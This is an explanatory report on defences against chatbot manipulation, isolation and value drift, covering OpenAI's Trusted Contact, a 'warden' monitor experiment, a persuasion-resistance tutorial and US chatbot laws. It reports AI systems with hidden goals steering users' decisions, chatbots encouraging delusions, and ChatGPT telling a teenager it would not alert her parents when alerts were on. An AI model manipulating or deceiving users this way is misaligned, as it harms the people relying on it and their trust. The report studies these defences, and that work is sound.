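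OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the conversation. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour, but it launched the feature without evidence that the alerts prevent harm. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would probably not have sent an alert about Allan Brooks, who believed he had broken the world's encryption.

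Companies can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length. However, these limits would also make a company's chatbot less useful for everything else.

### A second AI that warns the user

A friend usually hears about a conversation after it has ended, whereas a second AI system can read each message as it arrives. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system, called a warden, with 120 people. The warden privately advises the user when it detects manipulation, but it can't block anything.

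Each participant made four decisions with the help of an AI system, such as choosing one of three investment funds. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. A random half of the participants also had a warden, a second AI model that monitored the first. People without a warden made the decision that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for people with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it monitored, so a warden may not need to be as capable as the most persuasive systems.

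The warden helped least in hiring decisions, where the reduction was 19 percentage points and not statistically significant, compared with 38 to 45 points for the other decisions.

The warden also sometimes gave bad advice about honest AI systems. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user.

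Whether a warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that five of every 100 conversations are manipulative and the warden has the same effects as in the experiment. It would prevent about two bad decisions (5 × 0.35) and spoil about eight good ones (95 × 0.086). The two numbers would be equal if about 20 of every 100 conversations were manipulative. This calculation doesn't account for some mistakes being more serious than others. Some people who refused an honest AI access to a folder sent it the files it needed instead, while someone who falls for a fraud could lose their savings. A warden probably makes more sense for large payments than for everyday questions.

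Evidence on using a second AI to protect people from unhealthy attachment is much weaker. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude could recognise one-sided emotional relationships in 30 conversations that Claude itself had invented. Claude judged each conversation five times at every step. When all five judgements had to agree, it caught all ten unhealthy conversations and wrongly flagged none of the others. When a simple majority was enough, it also flagged six of the ten conversations in which the chatbot was merely flattering. No real users took part, and real attachments are likely to be less obvious.

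### Training people before the conversation

Telling people that an AI was about to persuade them did not detectably weaken its influence in the conspiracy experiment described earlier. Teaching them how AI systems work may help more. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that would earn the highest reward. Some of the examples show how models learn to use emotional appeals.

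The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half of those who watched the video were persuaded, for example, that would mean about 37% were persuaded after the tutorial, a reduction of about a quarter in the number of people persuaded.

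The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds. The conversations also took place straight after the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether people would still be more resistant a month later.

The tutorial may also make people resist good causes, since fewer people donated to charity after it. Among people who gave money, the average amount after the tutorial was higher for charity ($72 compared with $63) and lower when the AI gave no cause ($43 compared with $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people became more discerning, but the comparison includes only people who gave money, and the tutorial may have changed which people did.

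A group could easily make such a tutorial a community practice. A book club, for example, could do it together and then discuss where chatbots had used the same techniques in their own conversations. Discussion might make the lessons last longer, but the experiment tested people individually.

### What the chatbot laws require

Sixteen American states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The early laws mostly require notices and crisis referrals. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* reports that New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day for breaking its 2025 law. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

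Newer laws regulate how a chatbot behaves with children. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that passed the state's House, lists eight kinds of manipulation that companies must take reasonable steps to prevent. New York followed in October 2026 with a list of 12 forbidden features, which The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) describes. California's newest rules, Adam's Law, replace the parts of its 2025 law that concerned minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

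| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. No harmful exploitation of age, disability or poverty. |
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | A notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. Crisis referrals. |
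| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person. Crisis referrals. A reminder every three hours for known minors to take a break. |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Notices every three hours, or every hour for minors. With minors, no feigned distress when they leave and no promotion of isolation from family or friends. |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | With minors, no flattery, no claims to have emotions, and no encouragement of secrecy or self-isolation. |
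| California, Adam's Law | January 2027, but mostly July 2027 | Age checks. Default limits for children of one hour at a time and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. |

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced manipulation, isolation or value drift. Three of the six laws are not yet in force. From July 2027, companies must tell California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These counts will be hard to interpret, because they could rise if chatbots detected more crises or if more users were in crisis.

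Notices may not do much. Oduro reports that the people Data & Society interviewed already knew they weren't talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. In the device logs that Maheux and colleagues studied, even the heaviest user spent less than three hours a day on AI apps, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would have reached very few of those young people, if any. Long sessions also may not be the best warning sign. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found significant differences between groups in how often they used chatbots, and contrasts this with laws that focus on long sessions.

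Bans on particular behaviour target the harms more directly, but they are harder to enforce. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that New York's law leaves several categories vague, which makes it unclear when an ordinary responsive conversation becomes illegal. JCOTS says that state attorneys general often lack the resources to investigate. The EU ban applies only where a technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove for value drift, since the person affected may be content.

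These American laws protect adults much less than they protect children. The widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening would receive notices and, in a crisis, a hotline number. The New York and Washington rules on manipulation would not stop his chatbot from flattering him or pretending to be sad when he leaves.

### What happened after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Research on the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that a law can also have less effect than its supporters expect. This 2025 US federal law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. The harm differs from the three discussed so far, but researchers have at least measured what happened after the law passed.

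Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted posts on three websites between November 2024 and September 2025. They compared each site's sexual deepfake sections with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections, which had followed a similar trend before the Take It Down Act. They measured the law's effect from 28 April 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the bill. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down.

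Activity on all three websites then rose above what the comparison predicted. A deepfake section on one unnamed forum had about 737 more posts a week, and another website had about 103 more posts a week tagged "AI-generated". On 4chan, an anonymous message board, a section for sexual requests had about 3,294 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, often of the poster's girlfriend, classmate or colleague.

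These results do not show that the law caused the rise, for several reasons:

- **The shutdown.** Users of MrDeepfakes may have moved to the other websites. Their move probably doesn't explain everything, because MrDeepfakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over seven years, although it may have been busier by the end.
- **British law.** On the first forum, posts began to rise in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act.
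- **An outage.** 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its earlier trend a less reliable guide.
- **Better AI tools.** If it became easier to make deepfakes that spring, deepfake sections would have grown faster than other sections without any new law.

The study also ended before the law's removal rules took effect, so it can't show whether they work. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. The study does show that passing the law and closing MrDeepfakes, a major website, did not reduce activity on these three sites over the next five months, so the closure alone would have been a misleading sign that the problem was shrinking.

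### The three kinds of defence compared

The table compares the defences against each harm. Legal defences include the laws above, and technical ones include both product features and AI-generated warnings.

| Harm | Defence | Best evidence | Speed | Reach | Who bears the cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Community | Experiments on dissent and second opinions, but none on discussing an AI's arguments with a friend | Minutes to days | People who have someone to ask | Friends and relatives | The user asks nobody, or the friend relies on the same chatbot |
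| | Technical | A warden cut manipulative AI's success from 65% to 30% | Seconds | Users of products that include it | Companies | Warnings about honest advice |
| | Legal | No measured effect | Years | The whole EU, but mostly children in the US | Companies and taxpayers | Vague terms and little enforcement |
| Isolation | Community | Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by 9% in two weeks, compared with 2% for a chatbot | Weeks | People willing to meet others | Friends and volunteers | The most isolated people never join |
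| | Technical | Tests of whether break reminders appear, but not of whether people then see their friends | Hours | Users on the right type of account | Companies | The reminder never appears |
| | Legal | No measured effect | Years | Mostly children | Companies and taxpayers | Notices tell users what they already know |
| Value drift | Community | Interviews with 18 effective altruists | Months to years | Members who stay | Members | The whole group drifts together |
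| | Technical | Chatbots told to promote no values still shifted people's priorities briefly | Immediate | All users of a model | Companies | Nobody notices a slow change |
| | Legal | No measured effect | Years | Unclear, as no law aims at it | Companies and taxpayers | Nobody can prove harm |

The strongest evidence on protection from manipulation concerns a technical defence, whereas for isolation it concerns human contact. A plausible reason is that a second AI can spot a misleading argument about an investment fund but can't provide human company.

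Readers can't rank the defences by comparing numbers from different rows, because those numbers measure different things. The warden experiment counted decisions within a single session, while the trial with first-year students measured loneliness after two weeks. That result is about loneliness, not isolation, though a new texting partner is itself a form of contact.

Rules that online communities set for themselves are harder to place in the table. Bans on AI answers reduced suspected AI text on Stack Exchange, but the researchers did not measure whether the bans protected anyone from manipulation.

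### People with nobody to rely on

Community practices often fail the people who most need them. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, for example, scam targets with nobody to consult were more likely to lose money. Oduro reports that chatbot users described telling chatbots about shame, grief or relationship worries that they felt unable to share elsewhere. Those users would struggle to follow advice to talk to a friend.

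The person nearest to a user can also be the wrong one to alert. Common Sense Media's testers played several characters, including a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died and whose father abused her. If the alerts had worked, ChatGPT would have sent one to her father. An alert to a school counsellor or an aunt would have been safer for her.

Another objection is that relying on community support is unfair. A company chooses how its chatbot talks and earns money from the time people spend with it, but if the chatbot harms someone, that person's friends have to deal with the consequences, unpaid. For example, volunteers at the Human Line Project answer messages day and night from people whose chatbots encouraged their delusions. The volunteers' success may reduce the pressure on companies to prevent such cases.

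Common Sense Media's results may include an example of this shift. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, ChatGPT advised teenagers to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the replies that called for crisis help, up from 87%. But it referred them to a specific medical or mental health professional in only 58%, down from 68%. OpenAI may not have intended this, and a parent may be the best person to tell. But referrals to professionals and to hotlines both fell, so more depends on what the adult at home knows.

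People need protection now, and California's limits on children's use won't apply until July 2027. That is a good reason to give advice on community practices, but not to let it replace action by companies. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have largely failed to prevent harm. If chatbot companies behave the same way, friends will keep compensating for faulty products unless the law makes companies fix them.

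A fair test of the advice is whether it leaves the company with as much to do as before. A leaflet on how parents can respond to an alert passes, because the company still has to send the alert. A company fails if it tells users to ask their friends whether they are becoming too attached while its chatbot tells them they don't have to stop.

### How the defences can work together

Many technical defences work only if another person responds. Suppose 1,000 adults reach a crisis while using ChatGPT, and 100 of them have a Trusted Contact. If the system detects 80 of those 100 crises and three-quarters of the contacts respond well, 60 people get help from someone they trust. Perfect detection would raise that to 75, while doubling the number of people with a contact would raise it to 120. OpenAI can improve detection by itself, but it can't supply people with friends who will accept the role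 and know what to say.

Laws can stop a chatbot from undermining the support a user gets from friends and family. Washington's bill covers chatbots that encourage minors to withhold information from their parents, and Adam's Law covers those that discourage a child from sharing health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. Neither rule gives a child someone to talk to, but if she already has an adult she trusts, such as an aunt, her chatbot should no longer persuade her to keep quiet.

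A law can also make a family's rule easier to keep. When a parent limits chatbot use to two hours a day, the child may complain that everyone else is allowed more. Under Adam's Law, two hours will be the default for every child who uses a companion chatbot in California, so that complaint will be less convincing. Any parent can raise the limit, though, and each one who does makes it harder for other parents to keep it. Parents in the same class could agree to leave the default alone, much as families who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge agree to delay smartphones.

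Online communities need a different kind of law from those in New York and California, which require notices telling chatbot users that the chatbot is not human. These notices don't help the members of a recovery forum if a user then pastes the chatbot's reply into a discussion as his own. If a law required companies to put a hidden mark in their chatbots' text, the forum's software could recognise the mark and remind him of the disclosure rule before he posted. Moderators would have to guess less often, so they would accuse fewer innocent people. Someone determined to deceive the forum could still retype the text or use a model that adds no mark.

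The defences can also undermine one another. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may alert her parents might stop confiding in it, or move to a chatbot without alerts. Common Sense Media's testers saw ChatGPT tell a teenager that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were on. A girl who believed this and then saw her mother open an alert might not trust ChatGPT or her mother with her next problem. Her mother could avoid this by telling her about the alerts when they link their accounts and agreeing with her on what will happen if one arrives.
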